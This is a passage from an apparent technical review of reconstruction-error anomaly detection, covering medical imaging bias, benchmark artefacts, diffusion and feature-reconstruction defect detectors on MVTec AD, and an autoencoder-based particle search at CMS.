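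Code-space error and reconstruction error were only moderately correlated (0.36 to 0.49 on three datasets). In videos of three mice, the typical record with missing points had a higher code-space error than one with fully tracked mice (1.84 against 1.39), but a slightly lower reconstruction error (0.0031 against 0.0034). The incomplete pose did not fit the codebook well, but the decoder still reproduced it, including the zeros in place of the missing points. Of the records with a high code-space error and a low reconstruction error, 64% had missing points. Fast movements tended to raise both errors.

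This sensitivity was useful to Li and colleagues, who wanted to find frames where the body points were not enough and the model should use the video. Someone looking for unusual behaviour would instead find many mice that were merely out of view. The code-space error was also a poor detector of small tracking mistakes. When the researchers displaced a single body point, even by a large distance over 32 consecutive frames, 30.8% of the altered records were in the top quarter by code-space error, compared with 25% expected by chance. Displacing all of a mouse's points by the same large amount raised the share to about 41% when the points moved together and 52% when they moved independently.

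### Healthy people with high scores

A healthy person's medical scan can score high because of the scanner or normal anatomy. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained several detectors on nearly 3,000 brain scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89. They set the thresholds on separate scans with known lesions, then measured the share of healthy tissue that the detectors flagged in other people.

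The false positive rates differed widely between three datasets of healthy people. They were highest overall on scans from 1.5-tesla scanners, which Frotscher and colleagues attribute to lower image quality and the small number of such scans in the training data. They were lowest on a dataset that resembled the training data.

A fourth dataset contained 725 healthy people from a study of ageing. Every detector flagged more tissue in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. Frotscher and colleagues list a single scanner for this dataset, so scanner differences are unlikely to explain these results. They attribute the age effect to normal changes in the brain. The training data may also have contributed, since more than half of the scans came from two collections, one of young adults and one from a study of development in childhood and adolescence.

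Testing only patients would not have revealed this bias, because among patients with brain tumours, only one detector outlined tumours significantly less accurately in older people. The scanner did affect results in patients. When Frotscher and colleagues compared stroke patients with similar amounts of damaged tissue, most reconstruction-based detectors did significantly worse on those with large lesions when the scanner was absent from the training data. Most detectors that compare a neural network's internal features were unaffected.

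More training data of the same kind may not reduce the bias. When Frotscher and colleagues cut the training set to 92 scans, most detectors found lesions about as accurately as before, and most false positive rates barely changed. The experiment didn't test more varied data, so scans from more machines or more older people might still help. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of the field, also lists three sources of false positives in healthy tissue: differences in age, differences in scanner, and diseased scans making up as little as 3% of the training data.

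In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) tested how much a group's share of the training data matters by training 1,560 models on chest X-rays from three large collections. Their main detector was an autoencoder that reconstructs features another network extracts from the image. They trained only on images without a diagnosed disease and varied each group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images fixed.

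Measuring AUROC separately within each group would not reveal the bias. Suppose scores in group A are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for healthy people and 1 for diseased people. In group B every score is 0.5 higher. The AUROC is 0.76 within each group, but a shared threshold that flags 5% of healthy people in A flags 12.6% of those in B. Meissen and colleagues therefore compare the healthy members of one group with diseased people from the whole test population. If each group has the same number of diseased people, this subgroup AUROC is 0.81 for A and 0.70 for B.

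A subgroup's AUROC rose almost linearly with its share of the training data. Meissen and colleagues could predict the AUROC for any mixture from the results at 0% and 100%, with an average error of at most about 0.006. The relationship was much weaker for white patients than for the other groups.

Training on equal shares of each group did not remove performance differences by sex or age. In one collection, a model trained on equal numbers of men and women had a subgroup AUROC of 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. The gap there was smallest when the training data included no men, partly because detection became worse for men. In the other two collections, the gap between the sexes was smallest when women made up 70% of the training data in one and 80% in the other. Detection was better for older patients than for younger ones in two collections and worse in the third. The main detector showed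 no significant difference by race after balanced training.

Gaps could compound when a patient belonged to two disadvantaged groups. In a training set that reflected one hospital's patients, the difference between men and women was 0.042 among the young and 0.085 among the old. Comparing only men with women, or only young with old, would have understated the problem for older women.

One sex has more false alarms in the brain scans and the other has more in the chest X-rays, so neither result supports a general rule about men or women. Not all studies find large gaps. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024), which uses images of faces, reports that autoencoders were fair to most groups. It also concludes that natural differences between groups can make an algorithm unfair even when the data has no flaws.

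### Why equal group sizes can leave a gap

In *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018), Samadi and colleagues showed that PCA can reconstruct one group's data less accurately than another's, even when both groups have the same number of samples. On photographs of faces, the error was higher for women than for men, and it stayed higher when the researchers sampled equal numbers of each.

One cause is competition for room in the latent representation. Suppose two groups have the same mean. Group A varies only along one direction, with a variance of 10, and group B only along another at right angles to it, with a variance of 6. With equal group sizes, the variance in the combined data is 5 along A's direction and 3 along B's, so a model with a one-number code keeps A's direction. The options are:

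| Model | Error for A | Error for B | Average with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, equal group sizes | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| PCA, more than 62.5% of the data from B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Direction between the two | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| PCA with a two-number code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, changing the group sizes only reverses the gap between the groups' errors. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) proposes an autoencoder with learnable weights to reduce the effect of group imbalance. Simply weighting the groups here would have the same effect as changing their sizes, so it would not equalise the errors either.

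Fair PCA changes the objective instead. It compares each group's error with the lowest error a model of the same size could achieve if fitted to that group alone, and minimises the larger of the two differences. In the example, this gives the direction between the two. Both groups then have an error of 3.75, but the average rises from 3 to 3.75. For two groups, the proposed algorithm may need one additional dimension, hence the paper's subtitle, *One Extra Dimension*.

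A gap can also arise because one group varies more. Suppose both groups share the directions that the model keeps, and the model drops 100 directions, in each of which A has a variance of 0.02 and B has 0.03. The errors are then 2 for A and 3 for B for any mixture of the groups, provided the model keeps the same directions. Fair PCA would not change this if those directions are already best for each group separately. A shared threshold would still flag more of B. Meissen and colleagues also suspect that some groups are harder for a model to represent, although they mention errors in the disease labels as another possible cause of the gaps.

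Using a separate threshold for each group can equalise false positive rates, but Meissen and colleagues point out that the user may not know which group a person belongs to. Groups also shrink quickly as characteristics are combined. Three characteristics with two values each define eight groups, so a sample of 1,000 healthy people gives about 125 per group, with only one or two above the group's 99th percentile.

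### Benchmarks that reward artefacts

GenImage is one of many benchmarks in which a detector can score well for the wrong reason. In 2021, Wu and Keogh argued that many popular benchmarks for detecting anomalies in time series were flawed. A single line of code could find many of the anomalies, for instance by flagging large jumps between neighbouring values. Some labels were wrong, and in some datasets anomalies tended to occur near the end of a recording, because recording stopped when the machine failed.

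With this timing, a detector can score well just because its error drifts upwards. If every anomaly lies in the last tenth of its recording, a score equal to the time since the start has an AUROC above 0.9. In Sakurada and Yairi's satellite test, kernel PCA's drift raised its errors on the fault as well as on much of the healthy data, and this would have counted somewhat in its favour if the test had been scored by AUROC.

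The rules for counting detections can inflate results too. Gautam and colleagues use point-adjusted F1, a common choice for time series, which counts all time steps of a labelled anomaly as found if the detector flags any one of them. Suppose 5% of time steps are anomalous, in stretches of 300, and a detector flags 1% of time steps at random. It will flag at least one time step in about 95% of the stretches, and its adjusted F1 will be about 0.89. Its F1 without the adjustment would be about 0.02. The adjusted F1 of Gautam and colleagues' detector ranged from 0.34 to 0.98 across ten groups of datasets. These results are hard to judge without a random detector's score on the same data.

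Researchers often create benchmarks by taking a classification dataset and labelling one class anomalous, as Hawkins and colleagues did with malignant tumours. These "anomalies" may form a large, uniform group, unlike the varied and unexpected faults users hope to find. They may also differ from the normal class in brightness, file size or recording equipment. A detector may therefore separate the two classes without having learned what is typical of either.

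*A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) found that inconsistent evaluation made published results on tabular data difficult to compare. One reason is that researchers split the data differently. For example, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal records has an F1 of 0.75 on a test set with 100 anomalies and 1,000 normal records, but 0.92 with only 100 normal records.

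Which class counts as a detection matters even more. If 5% of records are anomalous, a program that never raises an alarm has an F1 of 0.97 when normal records count as detections and zero when anomalies do. The 2022 evaluation therefore computes F1 for the rarer class. It also trains on normal data only and puts every anomaly in the test set. These rules make results easier to compare, but they don't remove artefacts from the data.

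### Checking a score for artefacts

A user can start by looking at the highest-scoring inputs and maps of where their errors occur. Thousands of images are too many to inspect one by one, so Storey-Fisher and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to compress the error maps, then arranged the compressed maps by similarity. Red streaks, possibly from satellites, formed one cluster, and green smears from bright stars or satellites formed another. The interesting galaxies grouped less clearly, and finding them still took a lot of visual inspection.

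The next check is whether the score depends on nuisance variables, which are properties that should not affect the result, such as scanner, file format, number of missing readings or time since calibration. One way to test this is to fit a regression that predicts the score from these variables on held-out normal data. Suppose scanner 1 gives healthy people an average error of 10 and scanner 2 an average of 16, each with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 16 would then flag about 0.1% of healthy people on scanner 1 and half of those on scanner 2. Subtracting the predicted error from each score would remove this difference.

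Fitting the regression on data that includes anomalies can hide real anomalies. If a hospital sends most of its seriously ill patients to scanner 2, the regression may attribute their high errors to the scanner and subtract them. A related test ranks the benchmark's anomalies using only the nuisance variables. If file size alone gives an AUROC of 0.95, a similar result from an autoencoder is weak evidence that it has learned anything more useful.

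When a user can produce the suspected artefact deliberately, a paired test is more convincing than a regression. Grommelt and colleagues compressed the same photographs by different amounts, so differences in their content could not explain the change in results. A user can test reconstruction error the same way, by scoring the same normal inputs before and after removing a channel or saving the files in another format.

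A final check is to compare false positive rates between groups at the threshold the detector will use. This takes more data than an overall test. With 200 healthy people in a group and a true false positive rate of 5%, the measured rate typically differs from the true one by about 1.5 percentage points. Separating rates of 5% and 8% by two standard errors takes more than 500 healthy people in each group. The comparison should also include the share of anomalies caught in each group, because raising the threshold for a group with many false alarms can make the detector miss more disease in that group.

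## Repairing images with diffusion models and rebuilding features

An autoencoder can leave out an anomaly because its compressed code is too small to represent it. A diffusion model adds noise to the image, then fills in the hidden detail using what it learned from normal images. Feature reconstruction also uses an encoder and decoder, but it reconstructs the internal activations of a pre-trained network instead of pixels. Researchers often test both methods on *MVTec AD*, a set of 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of objects and textures. Its training images show only flawless products, and its test images include more than 70 types of defects, such as scratches and dents.

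### Adding noise and removing it

The model trains on normal images and learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. *Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology* (2026) describes the usual way to score a new image $x_0$:

1. Mix the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises.
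2. Remove the noise in $t$ small steps with the trained network.
3. Take the mean squared difference between the result and the original.

Suppose a scratch on a wooden surface changes each pixel it covers by 0.5. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, this change shrinks to 0.47 under noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Much of the scratch remains visible, so the model will probably reproduce it. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, the change shrinks to 0.05 under noise with a standard deviation of almost 1. The model then has to generate a new surface, and it has only learned to generate surfaces without scratches. But the wood grain shrinks by the same factor, so the model generates new grain too, and the difference from the original grain adds to the reconstruction error.

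The right amount of noise depends on the defect. In an example from *GLAD* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 300 steps of noise were enough to repair a scratch, but restoring a missing component took 900. At 900 steps the model also moved a component that had been in the right place, which the comparison with the original would flag as a defect. *GLAD* therefore chooses the noise level separately for each image. It denoises from a high level and compares each intermediate result with the original image at the same noise level. When the two start to differ, it starts the final reconstruction from a slightly higher noise level.

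A model can reconstruct healthy images accurately and still detect anomalies poorly. *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024) reports that a diffusion model using a low level of Gaussian noise reproduced healthy scans with a mean absolute error of only 0.013, but its AUROC was 0.435, worse than guessing. Simplex noise, which varies smoothly across the image, raised the error on healthy scans to 0.034 and the AUROC to 0.708.

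### Starting from the test image itself

Adding noise to the whole image also destroys the healthy surroundings that the model needs to repair a defect. In one example from *Correcting Deviations from Normality* (Beizaee, Lodygensky and colleagues, 2025), this turned a picture of wood into one of tile. The paper's model, DeCo-Diff, adds no noise to the test image. A pre-trained VAE first encodes the image as a grid of latent values. During training, the researchers add noise to random patches of this grid or swap in patches from other images, and the network learns to predict the difference between each patch and its original, which is zero for an unaltered patch.

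At test time, the network treats the encoded image as if some patches were noisy and removes the predicted deviation over several steps. Ideally, it changes only the defect. The anomaly map combines the changes in the latent grid and the decoded pixels.

### How much of a defect survives

Zhang (2026), in *SurvAD*, measured how well DeCo-Diff removes defects by pasting 395 synthetic ones onto normal test images, so the clean version of each image was available for comparison. The share of a defect that survives is 0 if the model removes the defect completely and 1 if it leaves the defect unchanged. The median share was 0.338 with one step and 0.583 with five, so with five steps the error map showed only about 42% of the defect's magnitude, or 17% in squared error.

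That more steps should repair less is surprising. In GLAD, more steps mean more noise, but here the number of steps only sets how finely the model divides the same range of noise levels. At each step the network predicts a clean image, and the sampler moves part of the way towards it. Let $a_k$ be the share of the defect in the current image, $r_k$ the fraction of that share which the prediction keeps (the retention), and $\rho_k$ the next noise level divided by the current one. Then

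$$a_{k+1} = \rho_k\,a_k + (1-\rho_k)\,r_k\,a_k .$$

If a step halves the noise level and the network's prediction keeps 34% of the defect, the next image contains $0.5 + 0.5\times 0.34 = 0.67$ of the defect. Even if the prediction contained none of the defect, half would remain in the next image. The output is the network's last prediction, so the final share is the last $a_k$ times the last $r_k$.

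With very many small steps, the recursion becomes an exponential law, where $\sigma$ is the noise level:

$$a_{\text{end}} = a_{\text{start}}\,\exp\left(-\int_{\sigma_{\text{end}}}^{\sigma_{\text{start}}} \bigl(1-r(\sigma)\bigr)\,\frac{d\sigma}{\sigma}\right).$$

Each halving of the noise therefore multiplies the defect by $2^{-(1-r)}$. This factor is 0.63 when the retention $r$ is 0.34, but 0.97 when $r$ is 0.95, so most of the repair has to happen while the noise level is high.

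Over DeCo-Diff's five steps, retention rose from 0.338 to 0.954. If it had stayed at 0.338, five steps would have left less of the defect than one. Part of this rise comes from exposure bias, the mismatch between the images a network trains on and the ones its own earlier steps produce. On the images that a perfect repair would pass through, retention rose only to 0.783. The recursion then gives a surviving share of 0.390 after five steps instead of 0.583. By this estimate, exposure bias causes 79% of the increase in the surviving share from one step to five. A single step avoids the problem because it applies the low retention found at high noise to the whole noise range.

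The recursion is algebra and holds for any network. The empirical claim is that retention depends on the noise level and not on the number of steps. Zhang tested this by predicting the surviving share for other numbers of steps from the five-step retentions alone:

| Steps | Synthetic defects, predicted | Measured | Real defects, predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.429 | 0.411 | 0.653 | 0.642 |
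| 3 | 0.539 | 0.535 | 0.751 | 0.756 |
| 9 | 0.603 | 0.605 | 0.805 | 0.803 |

The 1,220 real defects have no clean counterpart, so Zhang compared each with the most similar normal image that the model had not seen. Some of the difference between two such images is ordinary texture, which may be why the shares are higher.

Predictions were similarly accurate for three other diffusion models, including one trained only on everyday photographs. They were also accurate to within 0.025 for noise schedules, samplers and starting levels that Zhang had not used to measure the retention, except when a clean image was started below noise level 7. In that case the predicted share was 0.03 to 0.09 too high. DeCo-Diff normally starts at level 8 and works down to 0, so these errors begin just below its usual starting level. The law doesn't predict the retention itself, so a user still has to measure it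 on defects whose clean version is available.

### Normal detail follows the same law

The derivation also applies to patterns that aren't defects. Wood grain, for example, has a retention too, and the user wants all of the grain to survive. To compare the damage to the defect and to the grain, Zhang uses pixel average precision, which measures how well an anomaly map separates defective pixels from normal ones. It ranks all test pixels of one product by score, computes the precision down to each defective pixel, and averages the results. If the ranking runs defective, normal, defective, normal, the result is $(1/1 + 2/3)/2$, or 83%. The benchmark figure is the average over the 15 products.

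Average precision is stricter than pixel AUROC when defects are small. Suppose 1,000 of a million pixels are defective, and each scores higher than exactly 99% of the normal pixels. The AUROC is 0.99, but the average precision is only about 0.05, because 9,990 normal pixels score higher than every defective one.

DeCo-Diff has a pixel average precision of 76.8% on MVTec AD with five steps. It retains normal detail better than defects at every noise level (0.839 against 0.338 at the first step, and 0.991 against 0.954 at the last), but retention of the two usually rises and falls together. Using one step instead of five removed more of both the defects and the normal detail. This raised precision by 3.1 percentage points on metal grids, where surviving defects were the main problem, but lowered it by about 22 points on carpet and leather. Even choosing the best number of steps for each product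 using the test labels only raised precision to 77.4%.

Zhang also tried adding heavy noise only inside the true outline of the defect, which a user would not know. This gained 20.1 points on transistors but lost 9.7 on bottles, and the average gain was 1.8. With an outline estimated from the model's own anomaly map, the precision fell to 72.7% at best, because the estimate missed the defects that had survived.

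Changes to training had a similar limit. "Start matching" fine-tunes the network on images that enter the process the same way test images do. It cut the surviving share from 0.583 to 0.454 with almost no extra damage to normal detail, and raised the precision to 78.6%. Training on the images that the network's own steps produce removed more of the defects but also erased more normal texture, for a precision of 77.8%. None of the six changes to the path or four changes to training exceeded 78.7% precision. Ten attempts don't rule out a better method, but Zhang's explanation for the limit is plausible: at low noise, the network has difficulty distinguishing a thin scratch from a line of wood grain, so it tends to keep both or remove both.

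### Adding evidence to the error map

Zhang therefore leaves the reconstruction unchanged and trains a second, small network on synthetic defects to compare the original image, the reconstruction and the error map. This comparator can raise a pixel's odds of being defective by any amount, but can lower them by at most half. When Zhang removed the lower limit, the comparator learned to treat half-repaired defects as harmless differences in texture, and precision dropped to 75.2%, below that of the plain error map.

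Together, start matching and the comparator raised precision from 76.8% to 80.7%. Much of the gain comes from sharper defect outlines. DeCo-Diff's error map is blurred, so normal pixels next to a defect also score high. When Zhang excluded normal pixels within eight pixels of a defect, the comparator's own gain shrank from 2.6 points to 0.5. The image-level AUROC stayed at 0.992, so a factory that only needs to accept or reject each part would gain little.

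### Lower errors on memorised images

The comparator also has to learn what harmless errors look like, and training images are a poor guide to that. DeCo-Diff had set aside 362 normal images during training, which let Zhang separate the effect of memorisation from other differences between training and test photographs. For each image, Zhang took the 99.9th percentile of the anomaly map, a level that only one pixel in a thousand exceeds. The averages, in the map's own units, were:

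| Normal images | Average 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|
| Used in training | 8.4 |
| Held out from training | 22.3 |
| Test set | 24.4 |

For DeCo-Diff, nearly 90% of the gap in scores between training and test images was already present in the held-out images, so memorisation explains most of it. A threshold based on the training images would be far too low. The gap was smaller for Dinomaly, a feature-reconstruction model, which scored 5.4 on training images and 7.5 on normal test images. Because the two models' scores are in different units, the gaps are compared here as ratios. The test score was 1.4 times the training score for Dinomaly and 2.9 times for DeCo-Diff.

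The effect on the comparator was much smaller than you would expect from these figures. Training it on held-out images instead of memorised ones raised precision by an average of 0.4 points over three runs, which may be due to chance.

### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

*Dinomaly* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from DINOv2, a network that learned general visual features from a large collection of unlabelled photographs. DINOv2's weights stay frozen during anomaly training. The network divides a 392 × 392 pixel image into a 28 × 28 grid of patches, and each of its 12 layers describes every patch with a list of numbers, called features.

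Dinomaly adds up the features from layers 3 to 10 and passes them through a small network, called the bottleneck, to a decoder with eight layers. The decoder tries to rebuild the original features in two groups, the sum of layers 3 to 6 and the sum of layers 7 to 10. The pixels themselves never have to be rebuilt. If $g$ is a patch's true feature list in one group and $\hat{g}$ the rebuilt one, the error is the cosine distance

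$$1 - \frac{g\cdot\hat{g}}{|g|\,|\hat{g}|} ,$$

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The average over the two groups gives an anomaly map, and the mean of its highest 1% of pixels is the score for the image.

One model covers all 15 products, and this variety makes it easier for a decoder to learn to copy any input. Dinomaly discourages copying in several ways. Dropout sets a random 20% of the bottleneck's activations to zero during training, so the decoder has to restore normal features from damaged ones, as in a denoising autoencoder. The decoder also uses linear attention. Standard attention, which lets each patch gather information from other patches, can concentrate on the patch's own position and return its features unchanged. Linear attention spreads its weight across the image, so the decoder has to rely more on each patch's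 surroundings.

The loose training target also helps. The decoder has to match two sums of layers instead of eight separate ones, and patches that it already rebuilds well contribute only a tenth of their usual gradient. It therefore gets less practice at imitating the encoder exactly. Guo and colleagues tested these components on MVTec AD:

| Components | Image AUROC | Pixel average precision |
|---|---|---|
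| None | 0.984 | 63.0% |
| Dropout only | 0.991 | 66.2% |
| Linear attention only | 0.985 | 62.9% |
| Grouped layers only | 0.984 | 61.1% |
| Reduced gradients only | 0.990 | 64.1% |
| All four | 0.996 | 69.3% |

The detector already scored 0.984 without any of these components, so they refine a strong baseline. Grouping the layers helped only when combined with dropout. Guo and colleagues explain that grouping makes reconstruction too easy when nothing damages the features.

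A later version, described by Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, also subtracts the encoder's summary of the whole image from every patch. The same patch can then be normal in one setting and anomalous in another, like a car on a motorway and a car on a footpath. These are the results on MVTec AD:

| Detector | Image AUROC | Pixel average precision |
|---|---|---|
| DeCo-Diff, five steps | 0.992 | 76.8% |
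| SurvAD | 0.992 | 80.7% |
| Dinomaly | 0.996 | 69.3% |
| Dinomaly2, large encoder | 0.999 | 70.3% |

Feature reconstruction is slightly better than diffusion at deciding whether a part is faulty but worse at outlining the fault, probably in part because its patch grid is coarse. When Guo and colleagues enlarged Dinomaly's input from 280 to 392 pixels across, its pixel average precision rose from 65.2% to 69.3% while its image AUROC stayed at 0.996.

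### Results on harder benchmarks

MVTec AD no longer separates the best detectors at the image level. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (2025), a report on an anomaly detection competition, calls it nearly perfectly solved. In response, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues published *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025), with more than 8,000 images of eight harder cases, including transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes in lighting. Every method they tested averaged below 60% AU-PRO, which is the average share of each defect region that a detector finds over a range of low false positive rates. MVTec, the company behind the dataset, keeps the answers for part of the test set on its own server so that nobody can tune a detector to them directly.

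Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, measured how much a feature-reconstruction model's AUROC drops on MVTec AD 2. INP-Former uses the same kind of frozen encoder as Dinomaly, but its decoder works from six summaries, called prototypes, of the normal patterns in each test image. Liang and Osorio Rivera matched the published AUROC of 0.997 on MVTec AD, but got 0.634 after retraining on MVTec AD 2. Using one prototype instead of six raised this to 0.658, although six had clearly been better on MVTec AD. A setting chosen on an easy benchmark may therefore be wrong for a hard one.

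Results on other datasets are similar. Dinomaly2 has an AUROC of 0.921 on Real-IAD, which shows 30 kinds of object from five camera angles, and 0.867 on a collection of medical scans. On *Kaputt* (2025), a large dataset in which items and their poses vary widely, none of the anomaly detectors or vision-language models tested exceeded 0.57. A detector may have few normal examples of the item it has to judge because the items vary so much. Performance can also be uneven within one dataset. *RoBiS* (2025), a method built for MVTec AD 2, had an F1 for marking defective pixels of 87% on that dataset's fabric images and 2% on its images of cans.

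### What frozen features ignore and what they miss

A frozen network responds less to some changes that would produce large pixel errors. Cosine distance also ignores the length of a feature list, so multiplying all its entries by the same factor adds nothing to the score. *Panda* (2026), which adapts Dinomaly to pelvic MRI, gives robustness to variations in scan intensity as a reason for using features. In *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026), added image noise barely affected a detector based on frozen DINO features on four MVTec AD products, where its average AUROC was 0.989 on clean images and 0.988 on noisy ones. On a fifth product, bottles, its AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.742, so the robustness depends on the object.

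Changes in lighting and background still reduce detection performance. In tests by Liang and Osorio Rivera, INP-Former's AU-PRO was 34.5% on the hidden MVTec AD 2 images and 28.5% on the set with mixed lighting. The score was already low without the mixture, so lighting is only part of the difficulty. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds of MVTec AD with random textures, which lowered the performance of popular detectors by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) provides 119,880 images, taken from 12 viewpoints under 10 kinds of lighting, for studying such effects more systematically.

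*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) cites a warning that robustness to simulated capture shifts may not carry over to a real camera. It also cites evidence that detectors with almost perfect results on MVTec AD do worse on production data.

Comparing features patch by patch can also miss defects made of normal parts. *Flownomaly* (2026), which compares each patch's features with those of normal examples, shows two such failures. In one, two wires in a cable had swapped places, but each wire looked normal by itself, and the anomaly map was blank. In the other, a component was missing from a circuit board, but the bare board underneath resembled background in the normal examples, so the map was also blank. Dinomaly's decoder draws on the whole image and may do better on such cases, but it isn't explicitly trained to count parts or check their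 positions.

Very small defects can be missed simply because they cover so few pixels. *SuperAD* (2025) notes that some plastic fragments among the rice grains in MVTec AD 2 cover less than 0.1% of the image. At Dinomaly's input size, that is at most 154 pixels, fewer than the 196 in a single patch, so the patch's features describe mostly rice. Averaging the highest 1% of the anomaly map dilutes the signal further, because the fragment fills at most a tenth of those pixels. For Real-IAD, which has many tiny defects, Guo and colleagues average only the highest 0.1%.

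## How the score performs against other detectors and at the Large Hadron Collider

Large comparisons of detectors give little reason to choose reconstruction error by default. In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) ran 30 algorithms with default settings on 57 tabular datasets and measured AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. None of the 14 algorithms that used no labels was statistically better than the others. These 14 included PCA and DAGMM, a neural network that combines an autoencoder's reconstruction error with the density of its codes. DAGMM did worse than many older, simpler methods.

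Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024) compared more than 30 algorithms on 52 tabular datasets by AUROC in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*. The extended isolation forest, a version of isolation forest that also cuts the data at random angles, performed best overall. On some datasets, the distance to the nearest neighbours worked better. Bouman and colleagues concluded that these two methods were enough for their collection, so their recommended methods do not include autoencoders.

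Results on time series are similar. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 checked series from 40 datasets, and tested 40 algorithms on it. Simple networks and statistical methods often beat newer, more elaborate networks.

### Why the rankings change

Each detector has its own blind spots, so its rank depends on which anomalies a benchmark contains. Suppose the normal data are 1,001 points evenly spaced along the line from (0, 0) to (10, 10), and the detectors are fitted to these points and the anomalies together. One detector is PCA with one component. The other is the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour:

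| Input | PCA's summed squared error | Distance to fifth-nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Typical normal point | about 0 | 0.04 |
| One anomaly at (20, 20) | 0 | 14 |
| One anomaly at (6, 4) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Twenty identical anomalies at (6, 4) | 1.9 each | 0 |

PCA misses the point at (20, 20) because that point lies on an extension of the line. The neighbour distance misses the twenty identical anomalies because they are each other's neighbours. So a benchmark made from repeated faults would favour PCA here, and one made from extreme values would favour the neighbour distance.

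Neighbour distance also has trouble when normal data are dense in one region and sparse in another. If normal points are 0.01 apart in the dense region and 1 apart in the sparse one, an anomaly 0.3 from the dense region scores lower than normal points in the sparse one. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. In Han and colleagues' tests on artificial anomalies, LOF did best on local anomalies like this one, and neighbour distance did best on global anomalies, which are far from all the data.

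Bouman and colleagues found that neighbour distance performed best on datasets they called local, which seems to contradict this, but the two studies define "local" somewhat differently. Bouman and colleagues grouped real datasets by which algorithms did well on them, while Han and colleagues constructed each type by a set procedure. A user with no examples of anomalies can't use either definition to choose the right detector.

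Tuning also affects the comparison. An autoencoder has many more settings than a neighbour search, including code length and training time, and a default that works well on one dataset may work badly on another, as Cai and colleagues found for code length. Tests that use default settings may therefore understate how well a tuned autoencoder can perform. Liu and Paparrizos chose each detector's settings using separate labelled series, an advantage many users would not have.

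The same set of scores can look good or poor depending on the metric. *Reconstruction-based methods*, a documentation page for the related benchmark TSB-UAD, gives an example in which a small autoencoder trains on the first tenth of one heart recording and then scores all of it. Its AUROC is 0.98, but the area under its precision-recall curve is only 0.45. That area rises to 0.80 in a version of the metric that gives partial credit for alarms near a labelled anomaly.

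At the threshold used in the example, 63% of flagged time steps are anomalous and the detector catches 78% of the anomalous steps. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.45, which means that precision averaged less than 59% at stricter thresholds. Some of the largest reconstruction errors in the recording were therefore false alarms, despite the AUROC of 0.98.

### Looking for new particles without a theory

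The score's most demanding use is in particle physics, because nobody knows whether there are any anomalies to find. In *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions*, the CMS Collaboration (2024) looked for a heavy unknown particle that decays into two lighter ones, each of which produces a jet. The search used 138 inverse femtobarns of data from 2016 to 2018, which means that a process with a cross-section (a measure of how likely it is in a collision) of one femtobarn would have occurred about 138 times.

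The search was a bump hunt in the combined mass of the two jets. Ordinary collisions give a spectrum that falls smoothly as this mass increases. Random variation in the spectrum can hide the bump from a rare particle, so the search kept only events with unusual jets.

One of its five methods used a VAE. Its input was the momentum of the 100 most energetic particles in a jet, which is 300 numbers, and its code had 12. The particles have no natural order, so the error is the Chamfer distance, which matches each particle to the nearest one in the other set:

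$$d(X,\hat{X}) = \sum_{x\in X}\min_{\hat{x}\in\hat{X}}|x-\hat{x}|^2 + \sum_{\hat{x}\in\hat{X}}\min_{x\in X}|x-\hat{x}|^2 .$$

The anomaly score was the whole training loss, which included the VAE's code penalty as well as this distance. An event received the lower of its two jets' scores, so it scored high only if both jets looked unusual.

The training jets came from collisions in which the two jets leave at very different angles, where a new particle of this kind would rarely appear. This avoided relying on simulated jets, but the training jets differed from those in the search region. For example, they had less momentum on average. In *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) resampled 7.4 million of these training jets down to 1.9 million whose momentum and direction matched the search region.

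Twelve numbers can store the momentum of only four particles. But in simulated ordinary jets, the VAE also reconstructed the seventh most energetic particle fairly well, so it must have used regularities among the particles. It was visibly worse at this for jets from two hypothetical new particles, and the search depends on that difference.

### A threshold that varies with mass

A single score threshold would have spoiled the search by favoring high-mass events. There were 4.5 million events with masses between 1,650 and 2,017 GeV, but only 3,900 between 4,500 and 5,500 GeV. (A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass, and 1,000 GeV make one TeV.) High-mass events were similarly rare in the training data, so the VAE reconstructed them worse and gave them higher scores, whether or not they contained anything new.

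If a fixed threshold kept 5% of events in the lower range and 50% in the upper one, the ratio between the two ranges would shrink from about 1,150 to 115. The selected events would no longer follow the original smooth curve, and this distortion could hide a real bump or look like one.

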